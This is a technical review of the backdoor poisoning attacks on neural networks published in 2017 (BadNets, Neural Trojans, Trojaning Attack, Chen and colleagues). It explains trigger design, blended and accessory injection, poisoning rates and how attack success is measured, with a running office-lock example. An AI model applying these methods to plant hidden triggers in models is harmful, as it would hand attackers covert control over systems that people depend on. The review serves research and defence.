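# All-to-one, input-agnostic backdoor attacks: the 2017 setting and its dependence on distribution shift

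## What a backdoor attack is and how its success is measured

A backdoor attack plants a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model. The model handles ordinary inputs correctly, but when an input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger, it returns an output the attacker chose in advance. In 2017, two groups demonstrated such attacks on deep neural networks. Gu and colleagues attacked image classifiers with BadNets, and Chen, Liu and colleagues attacked face recognition in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. The best-known form of the attack is called input-agnostic because a single trigger works on any input, and all-to-one because the trigger always produces the same output.

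In an example adapted from Chen and colleagues, a camera at the door of a ten-person office sends photographs to a classifier that controls the locks. The classifier is a function f that takes an input x (here a photograph) and returns one label from a fixed list (here the ten people's names). When f returns the director's name, the locks open every room. Engineers build f from a training set, a collection of photographs each paired with its correct name y, by adjusting the network's parameters until its outputs match the names as closely as possible. They then check f on a test set of photographs that were not used in training.

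Data poisoning means tampering with the training set. Someone on the team that collects the photographs takes pictures of various colleagues, adds the same pair of glasses to each, and labels them all as the director. Each altered picture is a poisoned sample, the glasses are the trigger, and "director" is the target label. The engineers train the lock without knowing about the tampering. The network learns to associate the glasses with the director along with everything else, so a person wearing those glasses can enter as the director. The poisoning rate, the share of the training set that the attacker has altered or added, can be small. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) includes a test with 100 poisoned images in 50,000, or 0.2%.

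In a dirty-label attack, the standard term (*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, 2026), the attacker puts false labels on the poisoned training images. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned samples keep their correct labels. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, also lists two methods that don't require poisoned data: malicious training code and direct changes to a model's weights. Whichever method the attacker uses, a backdoor is defined by how the finished model behaves.

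### The trigger function and the label rule

Two functions describe that behaviour. The trigger function T takes a clean input and returns the same input with the trigger added, so that T(x) is the photograph x with the glasses on. The label rule r takes the true label y and returns the label the attacker wants for the triggered input. A perfectly backdoored model then satisfies two conditions for every input x with true label y:

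f(x) = y  and  f(T(x)) = r(y)

The first condition keeps the model useful and the attack unnoticed, and the second is the attack itself. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem in nearly the same way and distinguishes three label rules. In the table, t is the target label, s is one source class the attacker has chosen, and the labels run from 0 to K − 1.

| Form | Label rule | At the office door |
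|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | r(y) = t for every y | Anyone in the glasses becomes the director |
| One-to-one | r(s) = t; other classes keep their own label | Only the accountant in the glasses becomes the director |
| All-to-all | for example r(y) = (y + 1) mod K | Each person in the glasses becomes the next person on the list |

All-to-one and all-to-all are the common rules, but others are possible. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) points out that under both, the attacker fixes in advance which label a given input will receive. It describes an attack that lets the attacker choose any label at the time of use, with a trigger made to match that label.

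"All-to-one" describes r, while "input-agnostic" describes T and means that the same trigger works on every input. The notation T(x) alone does not imply this, since a function can change each x in a different way. For an input-agnostic trigger, T has to combine x with a fixed pattern, such as a particular pair of glasses.

An attack can therefore have one of these properties without the other. *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025) describes an attack on classifiers of motion-sensor readings in which a generator produces a different trigger for each input, while the target label stays the same. This attack is all-to-one, but its trigger is not input-agnostic. It worked on more than 90% of inputs on one dataset and more than 95% on two others, whichever target label the attacker had chosen. An attack can also be all-to-all with an input-agnostic trigger, for example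 if the same glasses make the classifier identify each employee as the next one on the list.

One-to-one attacks are hard to classify as input-agnostic or not, because the glasses never change but work only on the accountant. Abad and colleagues address this by separating two distinctions: whether the trigger pattern is static (the same for every input) or dynamic, and whether the attack is source-agnostic (works on inputs of every class) or source-specific. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) draws the same distinctions. An attack is "input-agnostic" in the full sense only if it is source-agnostic and its pattern is static.

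The field uses these terms more loosely. Popovic and colleagues treat "sample-agnostic" and "All2One" as synonyms, whereas Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in the survey *Backdoor Learning*, list whether the trigger is the same and whether the label is the same as separate criteria. Separating them is better, if only because the sensor attack would otherwise not fit the scheme. Merging the terms is still understandable, because a fixed trigger with a single target label is the simplest case to build and test. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), another review, also observes that most attacks and defences deal with input-agnostic triggers.

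### Three meanings of "targeted"

The word "targeted" causes more trouble, because it appears in the titles and definitions of this literature in at least three senses.

"Targeted" can mean that the attacker chooses the output, as in "target label". For example, if the attacker wants a lock to identify anyone wearing certain glasses as "director", the attack does not succeed when the lock gives the wearer some other wrong name.

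Chen and colleagues use the word "backdoor" mainly to distinguish their goal from that of earlier poisoning attacks, most of which tried to reduce a model's overall performance. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this older kind of attack availability poisoning and notes that the victim can usually detect it by monitoring ordinary performance metrics, which drop. A backdoor attacker wants those metrics to stay the same.

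In the remaining sense, a targeted attack changes the model's answer on one particular test item. Guo and Liu, in *Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, define it as control over a classifier's behaviour on "one specific test instance", and NIST similarly refers to a small number of chosen samples. At the office door, the attacker would poison the training set so that the model identified one existing photograph of him as the director, and he would not need to wear glasses. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey of poisoning by Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), classes such attacks as "training-only" because the attacker never has to alter an input after the model is deployed. A backdoor attacker has to alter both the training data and the input at test time, but achieves a much wider effect.

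An all-to-one backdoor is targeted in that the attacker chooses the output and leaves overall accuracy intact, but it is not aimed at a particular test item. For this reason, NIST lists targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning under separate headings. Guo and Liu use "targeted" more loosely and include BadNets in their comparison of targeted poisoning methods.

### Backdoors and adversarial examples

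An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. This attack, which security researchers also call evasion, happens entirely at test time and needs no access to the training data. It can look identical to a backdoor attack to someone watching the door, since in both cases a person wearing odd eyewear gets in.

Chen and colleagues compare their backdoor attack, which can use glasses as a trigger, with earlier work by Sharif and colleagues, who made adversarial glasses to fool face recognition. Those earlier glasses exploited weaknesses the model already had, and each wearer needed a specially designed pair. In the backdoor attack, the glasses can come from a shop and different people can share them, because the attacker has trained the model to respond to them.

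More generally, Goldblum and colleagues write that a backdoor trigger is meant to work on any input and on any model trained on the poisoned data. Some adversarial patterns also work across many inputs, and some carry over from one model to another, but these are less effective than alterations made for a single input and a single model. The distinction between backdoors and adversarial patterns is not always clear. Popovic and colleagues search a finished model for patterns that reliably force one output, and they count any such pattern as a backdoor vulnerability, "whether a deliberate or accidental" one. Measurements on the finished model can show that a pattern works, but not whether anyone put it there.

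### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Because the attack has two conditions, its evaluation needs two numbers. Clean accuracy is the probability that the model labels an ordinary input correctly:

Clean accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ]

The probability is taken over pairs (x, y) drawn from the data distribution, from which training and test examples are both assumed to come. Researchers estimate it as the fraction of a clean test set that the model classifies correctly, and compare it with the accuracy of the same kind of model trained on unpoisoned data.

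The attack success rate is the probability that a triggered input receives the target label. Turner and colleagues define it for the all-to-one case as follows:

Attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

The vertical bar means "given that", so the formula counts only inputs whose true label differs from the target. For the lock, one takes test photographs of the nine people who are not the director, adds the glasses to each, and records how often the output is "director".

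Neither number means much alone. A broken lock that labels every photograph "director" has an attack success rate of 100%, but its clean accuracy is only 10% if the test set shows ten people equally often. A working lock with no backdoor has high clean accuracy and an attack success rate near zero. Clean accuracy also cannot reveal the backdoor, because nobody in the clean test set wears the glasses that trigger it.

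Many papers leave out the condition y ≠ t, which can inflate the success rate. Li and colleagues define the rate over all triggered test inputs, and so does *LoRA as Oracle*. Suppose a lock that makes no mistakes is tested on 1,000 photographs, 100 of each person, with the director as the target and a trigger pair of glasses that has no effect. The lock still labels the director's 100 photographs "director", so counting over the whole test set gives an apparent success rate of 10%. Excluding those photographs gives 0 out of 900.

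A more realistic lock, which is right 95% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong names, gives almost the same result. It labels 95 of the director's photographs correctly. It mislabels 45 of the other 900, and one in nine of those mistakes, or 5, are labeled "director". The unfiltered rate is again 100 in 1,000, or 10%, and the filtered rate is 5 in 900, or about 0.6%. Those 5 are ordinary errors, so an unpoisoned model's rate is a better baseline than zero.

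Popovic and colleagues deliberately keep the target class in the test set, so that the number of test images is the same whichever class is the target. They remark that the difference is small when the success rate is close to 100%, and they are right. If the glasses work on a share a of the nine other people's photographs, and the director's own photographs are all still classified as the director, the unfiltered rate is 0.9a + 0.1. A true rate of 95% becomes 95.5%, but a true rate of 50% becomes 55%, and a true rate of zero becomes 10%.

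The inflation is therefore largest when the attack fails, which is the case that matters to anyone testing a defence or a changed trigger. Its size depends on the number of classes. With K equally common classes, a useless trigger scores 1/K, which is 50% for two classes and less than 0.1% for the 1,283 identities in Chen and colleagues' face data. With ten classes, a defence that had removed the backdoor completely would still appear to have left a tenth of it behind. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the defences they reviewed had been evaluated on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), which both have ten classes.

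The same reasoning applies to other label rules. A one-to-one attack should be scored only on inputs from the source class. In an all-to-all attack, the target label always differs from the true label, so no inputs need to be excluded.

### Distribution shift

Turner and colleagues' formula contains an assumption that is easy to read past. The test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, and the T applied at test time is the T applied in training. Distribution shift is the general name for any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets later, and machine-learning systems often do worse under it. A backdoor has two places where a difference can enter. If T′ is the trigger function at test time and D′ the distribution of the inputs at test time, the quantity that matters to an attacker at a real door is

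Pr[ f(T′(x)) = t | y ≠ t ],  with (x, y) drawn from D′

Trigger shift means that T′ differs from the T used in training. For example, the glasses may sit lower on the nose, catch the light, or come from another manufacturer. Some trigger shifts are deliberate. Turner and colleagues trained a model on a faint version of their trigger and also tested it with the trigger at full strength.

Data shift means that the inputs under the trigger differ while the trigger stays the same. For example, the office might hire new staff, or everyone might start coming to work in winter hats. The term also covers an attacker who had the wrong data from the start, and Turner and colleagues consider one with access only to images from a different dataset. The lock example already involves data shift. Researchers would normally compute the attack's success rate on the nine colleagues in the test set, but the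 person with most reason to wear the glasses is a burglar, whose face belongs to none of the ten classes and never appeared in training.

Many real changes are of both kinds. A new camera at the door changes how both the faces and the glasses look, so a fall in the success rate after the swap has two possible causes. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to hold one fixed, for instance by photographing the same people with the old camera and a second pair of glasses.

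## The first attacks of 2017 and the inputs they covered

Other groups besides Gu's and Chen's also worked on hidden triggers in 2017. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) came first, in August. Later that month, *Modular Learning Component Attacks* (Zhang, Ji and Wang, 2017) described "logic-bomb attacks" that reach a machine-learning system through a third-party component. *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) followed in October. In December, Chen and colleagues published their paper, and Ji, Zhang and Wang (2017) returned to harmful third-party components in *Backdoor Attacks against Learning Systems*, now using the term "backdoor".

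*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2017), from Purdue University, is harder to date. It first appeared as a technical report dated 2017, with no month. The group presented it at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2018.

Several of these groups claimed to be first. Chen and colleagues called backdoor attacks "a new type of attacks" four months after BadNets, and Zhang's group wrote "for the first time" in August and again in December. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the groups gave their attackers different kinds of access and chose different label rules.

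| Attack | Date | What the attacker controls | Where triggered inputs go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | August 2017 | The whole training process | One class to one target label; each class to the next; or each input to a random wrong label |
| Liu, Xie and Srivastava | October 2017 | The training of a network offered for sale | Every trigger image to one target label |
| Chen and colleagues | December 2017 | A small part of the training data | All to one target label |
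| Liu, Ma and colleagues | 2017, month unknown | A finished network, without its data | All to one target label |

The idea of a Trojan inside a neural network is older than these attacks. Liu, Ma and colleagues cite two papers, from 2013 and 2014, in which an attacker interferes with training so that the network can output encoded malicious commands, such as one that deletes a computer's files. The attackers of 2017 wanted only to make an otherwise ordinary model give a wrong answer.

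### BadNets and the untrusted trainer

Gu and colleagues start from the cost of training, which led users to rely on weights that someone else had produced. Large networks needed weeks of work on many graphics processors, so some users paid a cloud provider to train them. As a sign of the demand, they note that the price of one 16-processor Amazon machine hit its maximum of $144 an hour two days before the 2017 deadline for NIPS, the largest machine-learning research conference. Other users saved money by downloading a finished network and adapting it to their own task.

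In the outsourced version, the user tells the trainer the number of layers in the network, their sizes and the other fixed parts of its structure. The trainer returns the weights. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so they test the network on a validation set of labelled examples held back for this purpose. If accuracy reaches a threshold a*, the user accepts the network. The threshold might come from a contract with the trainer or from a simpler model that the user has trained in-house.

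A malicious trainer can produce the model's weights in almost any way, such as by adding mislabelled samples, changing the learning algorithm's settings or writing the weights by hand. He cannot change the structure the user specified, and he never sees the validation set.

Gu and colleagues state his goal formally. Let F*(x) be the label that an honestly trained network gives to input x, and F′(x) the label that the backdoored network gives. Let P(x) equal 1 if x contains the trigger and 0 if it does not, and let l(x) be the label the attacker wants. The attacker needs:

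accuracy of F′ on the validation set ≥ a*

F′(x) = l(x) ≠ F*(x)  for every x with P(x) = 1

This is similar to the pair of conditions in the previous section, but more general. P can be any property of an input, whether or not someone added it to a clean original. The label the attacker wants, l(x), may depend on the whole input, so l can express a one-to-one rule, an all-to-all rule or a more unusual one. Gu and colleagues also allow untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong label.

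Read strictly, the definition's inequality allows an all-to-one attack only if P excludes the inputs that an honest network already assigns to the target. If l(x) is always "director", for example, a photograph of the director in the trigger glasses contains the trigger, but an honest network would already label it "director", so the inequality fails for that photograph. Turner and colleagues later made the same exclusion in their success rate with the condition y ≠ t.

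### One pixel on a handwritten digit

The first experiments used the MNIST digits and a standard network that reached 99.5% accuracy without poisoning. Gu and colleagues tried two triggers in the bottom right corner of the image, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels. They checked that this corner was always dark in the clean images, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor.

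BadNets poisoned the training set by picking images at random and adding copies with the trigger and the attacker's chosen labels. In its "single target attack", the network should read a triggered digit i as digit j. BadNets tested all 90 ordered pairs of different digits with the single-pixel trigger. Counting any answer other than j as an error, the highest error on triggered images was 0.09%, when the attack turned 1s into 5s. That is one of the 1,135 ones in the standard MNIST test set. Error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than in the unpoisoned network, and in some cases slightly lower.

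Gu and colleagues' all-to-all attack makes the network classify each triggered digit as the next digit. Three separate networks could do this: one that classifies digits normally, one that outputs the shifted labels, and one that detects the trigger and selects which output to use. The attacker cannot add networks, so they tested whether the single standard network could learn all three functions, and found that it could. Its average error was 0.56% on triggered images and 0.48% on clean ones, compared with 0.50% on clean images for the unpoisoned network. They also found filters in its first layer that appeared to respond specifically to the trigger.

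The gap between 0.09% and 0.56% suggests that the one-to-one attacks also covered images the network would otherwise misread. In the all-to-all attack, the network has to recognise a digit before it can name the next one, so one would expect it to fail on triggered images about as often as on clean ones, and it does. The one-to-one attacks fail far less often. The unpoisoned network misreads 1.19% of clean 9s, yet the error in every attack on triggered 9s was below 0.09%. A network that had to recognise the 9 before looking for the pixel would probably have misread many of the same badly written 9s.

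More likely, the pixel alone was enough to trigger the attack. If so, these networks may have classified any digit with the pixel as the target, which would make the attacks all-to-one in practice. Gu and colleagues did not report how the networks classified the remaining digits when the pixel was added. Their description of the training data doesn't settle the question either, because it leaves open whether the data included copies of those digits with the pixel and their true labels. Testing the "9 becomes 4" network on 3s with the pixel would have answered it.

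The attacks also relied on the trainer's control. In some cases Gu and colleagues had to change the step size (how far the weights move at each update) and the batch size (how many examples go into each update) before training converged. Someone who can only add samples to a dataset cannot change these settings. Gu and colleagues also used high poisoning rates of 10%, 33% and 50%. They stress that the attack succeeds at "only 10%", but that is fifty times the 0.2% that Turner and colleagues tried two years later. An attacker who controls training has little reason to use fewer poisoned samples, as long as clean accuracy holds up. In these tests, as the share of triggered images rose, error on clean images rose and error on triggered images fell.

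### Stickers on American road signs

For a more realistic case, Gu and colleagues took a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs and trained a network to find each sign and classify it as a stop sign, a speed-limit sign or a warning sign. They used three triggers, a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. They pasted the triggers digitally onto the training images and scaled them in proportion to the sign.

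The one-to-one attack aimed to make the network read stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. It succeeded on 90.3% of them with the yellow square, 94.2% with the bomb and 93.7% with the flower. These rates were again higher than the same three networks' accuracy on clean stop signs, which was 87.8%, 88.4% and 89.9%. Some of the stop signs classified as speed-limit signs were therefore probably ones the network would not have recognised as stop signs even without the sticker. Gu and colleagues did not report what happened to warning signs with a sticker under this attack.

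Average clean accuracy was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the three networks, against 90.0% without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues call these averages comparable, which is true for the square and the flower. But accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3% to 76.3% with the bomb and by several points with the other stickers. A user who checked accuracy for each class might have become suspicious, but the user in the threat model checks only overall accuracy.

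The other road-sign attack put the yellow square on signs of all three classes and trained the network to give each one a random wrong label. The backdoored network's accuracy on signs with the square dropped to 1.3%. The unpoisoned network classified 82.0% of those signs correctly, down from 90.0% without the square, so the backdoor caused most of the drop to 1.3%. The backdoored network's accuracy on clean signs was 86.4%.

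The triggers in this attack and in the all-to-all attack on digits are both input-agnostic, but BadNets has no experiment that combines such a trigger with a single target label for all classes. Gu and colleagues also tried the stop-sign attack on a photographed sign, and retrained the American sign network on Swedish signs to see whether the backdoor survived.

### Neural Trojans and a trigger that is a whole image

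Liu, Xie and Srivastava also consider an untrustworthy supplier, in this case a vendor who sells a trained network as a finished hardware or software component. They borrowed the idea of adding something to a network from watermarking, where a trainer does this to prove who made it. As an example of a harmful addition, they describe an access-control system trained to recognise a spy's face as that of an authorised person.

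The spy's own face, without special glasses, is the trigger. Liu, Xie and Srivastava define triggers by their source. The buyer expects inputs from one distribution, which they call legitimate, and the attacker draws the triggers from another. They argue that this difference is necessary because the buyer's own tests would otherwise contain some triggers, which would lower the measured accuracy.

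The trigger in *Neural Trojans* is therefore itself a change in the data distribution. The notation T(x) does not fit it, because there is no clean input x underneath. If Q is the attacker's distribution, the success rate is simply

Pr[ f(z) = t ],  with z drawn from Q

The rule looks all-to-one because all triggers lead to one target label. But the attack is not input-agnostic in the usual sense, since the trigger is a particular person's face, which nobody can add to an arbitrary input to give someone else the same access.

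The experiment uses digits instead of faces, with handwritten MNIST digits as the legitimate inputs and 4s printed in computer fonts as the trigger images. Liu, Xie and Srivastava trained ten backdoored networks, one for each possible target label, on 60,000 handwritten digits and 864 printed 4s, a poisoning rate of about 1.4%. When tested on 152 other printed 4s, the networks assigned the target label to 99.2% of them on average. Clean accuracy averaged 97.77%, compared with 97.97% for a network without the Trojan.

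One of the ten networks had "4" as its target, so labeling a printed 4 as "4" was correct for that network. Excluding it would barely change the average, since the other nine would average about 99.1% even if it scored 100%. The test images differed from the training triggers, so the networks had learned to respond to printed 4s in general, whereas in each of Gu and colleagues' attacks on MNIST the trigger was identical in training and testing.

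A trigger from another distribution also gives the buyer something to look for. Liu, Xie and Srivastava tried three defences, each of which needs clean handwritten digits and no knowledge of the trigger:

- They trained ten detectors, one per digit, and rejected any image that none of them claimed. With decision trees as detectors, this caught 99.8% of the printed 4s but also rejected 12.2% of genuine handwritten digits.
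- They continued training the network on up to 12,000 clean digits. The share of printed 4s that still worked as triggers fell to 5.9%, and clean accuracy fell by about two points.
- They passed every input through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Having learned only from handwritten digits, the autoencoder badly distorted the printed ones, and 90.2% of them no longer set off the Trojan. Clean accuracy in the backdoored networks fell to 95.41%.

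It is unclear how much the detectors and the autoencoder would help against BadNets. A handwritten digit with one bright pixel in the corner never occurs in clean MNIST data either, so strictly speaking it also comes from a different distribution. But it differs from a legitimate input in only one of 784 pixels, while a printed 4 differs across the whole image. Liu, Xie and Srivastava did not test a small trigger on a handwritten digit.

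### Trojaning a finished network

Liu, Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who downloads a published model, alters it and publishes it again. The attacker can read and change every weight but has none of the original training or test images. The researchers considered this realistic because developers often share a trained model but keep the data to themselves.

An attacker without data has to generate some. For each person a face-recognition network could recognize, Liu, Ma and colleagues started from an average of many faces and adjusted its pixels until the network classified it as that person with high confidence. The resulting images rarely looked like those people, but they worked well enough for retraining.

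An arbitrary trigger is a poor match for this setting. According to Liu, Ma and colleagues, a logo chosen at random affects many neurons a little and none of them much. To turn such a weak signal into a reliable answer, the attacker would have to enlarge so many weights that ordinary recognition would suffer. They therefore let the network determine the trigger. The attacker fixes only its shape and position, and picks an internal neuron with strong connections to the layer before it. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the pixels inside that shape to make the following quantity as small as possible:

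cost = (v − n(x))²

Here n(x) is the neuron's value when the network receives image x, and v is a high value the attacker wants it to reach. In one face-recognition example, the neuron's value rose from 0 to about 107.

The attacker then retrains only the layers after the chosen neuron, to connect that neuron to the target label. Each invented face appears twice in the training data, once without the trigger and labelled as the person it represents, and once with the trigger and labelled as the target. This strengthens the path from the neuron to the target label and weakens other paths to it, so that the network doesn't also classify ordinary faces as the target.

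The attack's success depended heavily on the choice of neuron. On triggered images of people the network knew, it worked 91.6% of the time with a well-connected neuron and 47.4% with a randomly chosen neuron whose value the trigger could not change. In a separate comparison, building the trigger directly around the output for the target person worked 18.7% of the time, against 100% with an internal neuron.

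The attack is all-to-one by design. Liu, Ma and colleagues write that any valid input with the trigger produces the chosen output, and they tested this both on the original datasets and on outside data. For faces, the outside images showed none of the people the network had learned to identify.

| Network | Trigger | Loss of clean accuracy (points) | Success on original data | Success on outside data |
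|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Patch over 7% of the image | 2.6 | 95.5% | 100% |
| Speech recognition | Noise over 10% of the spectrogram | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Age recognition | Patch over 7% of the image | 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence attitude | 5 words in a 64-word input | 3.5 | 90.8% | 88.6% |

Liu, Ma and colleagues give average success rates of 96.58% on the original data and 97.15% on outside data in both the 2017 report and the conference paper. They also attacked a driving model in a simulator, using a roadside billboard as the trigger to make it turn slightly to the right. The model's steering error rose from 0.018 to 0.393 when the billboard was in view, and the car left the track.

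In face recognition, the trigger worked better on strangers than on people the network was trained to recognize. The difference grew when Liu, Ma and colleagues trained and tested with fainter triggers. At 70% transparency, the attack worked on 36.2% of the known faces and 91.0% of the strangers. This is probably because the trigger has to overcome a strong prediction for a known face but only a weak one for a stranger's. At the office door, the attack would therefore be more likely to work for the burglar in the glasses than for the nine colleagues on whom researchers would normally test it.

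The result for sentences calls for more caution, because Liu, Ma and colleagues don't mention excluding sentences that already had the target label, "positive". If half the test sentences were positive and all of those stayed positive, a rate of 90.8% would mean that the trigger worked on about 82% of the negative ones.

Liu, Ma and colleagues also tested whether the backdoor would survive a change of task. They retrained the last two layers of a backdoored age-recognition network to recognise gender. The retrained network's accuracy was 76.2% on ordinary faces and 56.0% on triggered ones. A clean network retrained in the same way scored 74.8% on triggered faces. The trigger could no longer produce its target label, which did not exist in the new task, but it still reduced accuracy.

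Liu, Ma and colleagues needed only a laptop to run the attack. Their timings for the face network add up to about three and a half days, nearly all of it spent generating the training images, although they say the attack takes less than a day even for a very complex model.

### How BadNets became a name for all-to-one attacks

Later papers often cite BadNets for all-to-one attacks, and its name is now commonly used for them. Gu and colleagues' poisoning procedure does not depend on how the triggered images are relabeled, so an experimenter who gives them all the same label has an all-to-one attack and can fairly say that the method comes from BadNets.

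The term "single target attack" probably helped readers mistake the stop-sign attack in *BadNets* for an all-to-one attack. It sounds like an attack with one target label for every input, and only the definition shows that Gu and colleagues also fixed the source class. Meanwhile, the all-to-one case was becoming the standard picture of a backdoor. *Neural Cleanse*, a later paper on defences by Wang, Yao and colleagues, introduces backdoors with a model that always identifies a face as Bill Gates if a certain symbol is present. A reader who comes to *BadNets* with that example in mind can easily misread the stop-sign attack in the same way.

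The loose usage matters when people compare numbers and assign credit. An all-to-one success rate listed under "BadNets" in a later paper comes from that paper's own experiments and does not correspond to the 0.09% and 0.56% error rates on MNIST. Among the 2017 papers, Liu, Ma and colleagues and Chen and colleagues were the ones who set out to send inputs of every class to one label by adding a trigger. It is uncertain which of the two came first because the Purdue report's date does not include a month.

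## The targeted poisoning setting of Chen and colleagues

Chen and colleagues wanted to show how little an attacker needs. Their attacker can only add a small number of samples to the training set. He doesn't know the network's architecture, hasn't seen the rest of the training set, and can't read or change the weights. The engineers train the network honestly with settings they choose, unlike the malicious trainer in Gu and colleagues' setting. Chen and colleagues describe this threat model as the weakest in the literature. Turner and colleagues later credited them with adapting backdoors to the standard poisoning setting, in which the attacker works through the data alone.

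In the office-lock example, the colleague on the photography team is this kind of attacker. Chen and colleagues had similar systems in mind, since companies were already using face recognition to log people in to payment apps.

### The target label, the key and the set of triggered inputs

Let D be the honest training set, with N samples, and let t be the target label. The attacker adds n poisoned samples, all of them labelled t, and the engineers unknowingly train on

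D_poison = D ∪ {(x₁, t), (x₂, t), …, (xₙ, t)},  with n much smaller than N

Besides the target label, the attacker chooses a key k, which is Chen and colleagues' word for the trigger, and a function Σ that turns the key into a set of triggered inputs, Σ(k). The attack success rate is then

Pr[ f(z) = t ],  with z drawn from Σ(k)

In their experiments, Chen and colleagues also required clean accuracy to stay above 95%.

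This definition is broader than one built on a trigger function T(x), because it doesn't specify where the members of Σ(k) come from. They can be many faces with one pattern on them, or many versions of a single picture. The definition also allows the poisoned samples to differ from the inputs in Σ(k), as in one of the attacks below, which uses a fainter pattern in training than at test time.

The formula does not exclude inputs that truly belong to the target, but with 1,283 people in the experiments this hardly matters.

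### One photograph or any face

Chen and colleagues divide keys into two families. An input-instance key is a complete input, such as a photograph of the attacker that he wants the lock to recognise as the director. Different cameras would record that photograph slightly differently, so Σ(k) has to contain variations of it. Chen and colleagues use random noise as a simple example:

Σ(k) = { clip(k + δ) : every entry of δ lies between −5 and 5 }

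Here k is a list of pixel values from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The clip function cuts any result outside that range back to 0 or 255. A red value of 200 can become anything from 195 to 205, while a value of 253 can rise only to 255. All the versions look like the same photograph to the human eye. To poison the training set, the attacker draws n of them and labels each one as the director.

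A pattern key is something that can go on top of an input, such as a pair of glasses, a cartoon or a sheet of random noise. It does not have to be a valid input itself. A pattern-injection function Π combines it with a face x, and the set of triggered inputs is

Σ(k) = { Π(k, x) : x is any face }

Only the pattern key is input-agnostic. In the second formula, x ranges over all faces while k stays fixed, so T(x) = Π(k, x) is a trigger function of the usual kind and anyone can wear the glasses. The first formula contains no x. Every member of its Σ(k) is a version of one photograph, which the network in effect learns to identify as the director. As with the spy's face in *Neural Trojans*, there is no pattern that a second burglar could use.

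Chen and colleagues expected an instance key to need fewer poisoned samples because it covers a much narrower set of inputs. Their noise formula makes that set very narrow. A change of 5 is about 2% of the pixel range, which is reasonable for sensor noise but too small to represent how a man's image varies as he walks up to a door. If he turned his head or stood in different light, most pixels would change by far more than 5. Chen and colleagues tested the same image with new noise, whereas *Neural Trojans* used new images as test triggers.

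### Three ways to put the pattern on a face

The simplest pattern-injection function, called blended injection, mixes the whole key image into the whole face:

Π(k, x) = αk + (1 − α)x

The blend ratio α runs from 0, which leaves the face unchanged, to 1, which leaves only the key. For example, if a skin pixel next to the eye has red, green and blue values of (200, 150, 120) and the key is purple at that point, (90, 40, 130), then α = 0.2 gives a red value of 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 200 = 178. Green becomes 128 and blue becomes 122, so the skin looks slightly duller. At α = 0.5 the pixel is (145, 95, 125), and the purple is much easier to see.

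How much a blended key changes a pixel depends on the face underneath. If the skin pixel had been darker, say (100, 70, 60), the same key at α = 0.2 would have lowered its red value by 2 instead of 22. The attacker still needs only one pattern, but the network has to recognise it from changes that vary from face to face.

Blended injection alters the entire image, and nobody standing in front of a camera can do that to themselves. Chen and colleagues therefore also tried accessory injection, which pastes a picture of an accessory onto the face. Let R(k) be the transparent part of that picture, where the face shows through. Then, for each pixel position (i, j),

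Π(k, x) at (i, j) = the key's pixel, if (i, j) is outside R(k)
Π(k, x) at (i, j) = the face's pixel, if (i, j) is inside R(k)

If a purple lens covers the pixel next to the eye, that pixel becomes (90, 40, 130) no matter who wears the glasses. A pixel on the cheek keeps its original value.

The remaining method, blended accessory injection, mixes the key with the face only where the accessory is:

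Π(k, x) at (i, j) = α × (key's pixel) + (1 − α) × (face's pixel), if (i, j) is outside R(k)
Π(k, x) at (i, j) = the face's pixel, if (i, j) is inside R(k)

Setting α = 1 gives accessory injection again, and a key with no transparent part gives blended injection. Chen and colleagues used α = 0.2 for the poisoned samples and α = 1 at test time. In the training images, the pixel under the lens is (178, 128, 122), so the tint is hard to see. In the test images it is (90, 40, 130), the colour of ordinary purple sunglasses.

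### Faces from YouTube

The images came from the YouTube Aligned Face dataset, which consists of cropped frames from 3,425 YouTube videos of 1,595 people. Chen and colleagues dropped everyone with fewer than 100 images, which left 1,283 people and around 600,000 images. They divided the images into separate sets for training the network, making poisoned samples and testing, with ten test images per person.

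This division represents an attacker who doesn't know the training set, since he never handles an image that the engineers use. But his faces come from the same collection as theirs and are cropped and aligned in the same way. Because the collection has only about two videos per person on average, many of his frames probably came from the same videos as theirs. He therefore has an excellent sample of the kind of data in the training set. The assumption that he doesn't know the network is more convincing, because no step in making the poisoned samples depends on the network.

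Chen and colleagues mainly attacked DeepID, a nine-layer face-recognition network that they trained from scratch on images of 47 by 55 pixels. Without poisoning, its accuracy was 97.83%. Because a security system should not admit people on a weak guess, they accepted a prediction only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85. Anything lower counted as "not sure", so the attack succeeded only if the network recognised a triggered face as the target with high confidence.

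For the instance key, Chen and colleagues picked a random photograph and a random target, added five noisy copies to the training set, and tested the network on the original photograph and 20 new noisy copies. In one run, the attack was meant to make the network identify a photograph of a man, Kevin Satterfield, as a woman, Louisa Baileche. In all ten runs, the attack succeeded on every test image, with a confidence of almost 1. Clean accuracy ranged from 97.50% to 97.85%.

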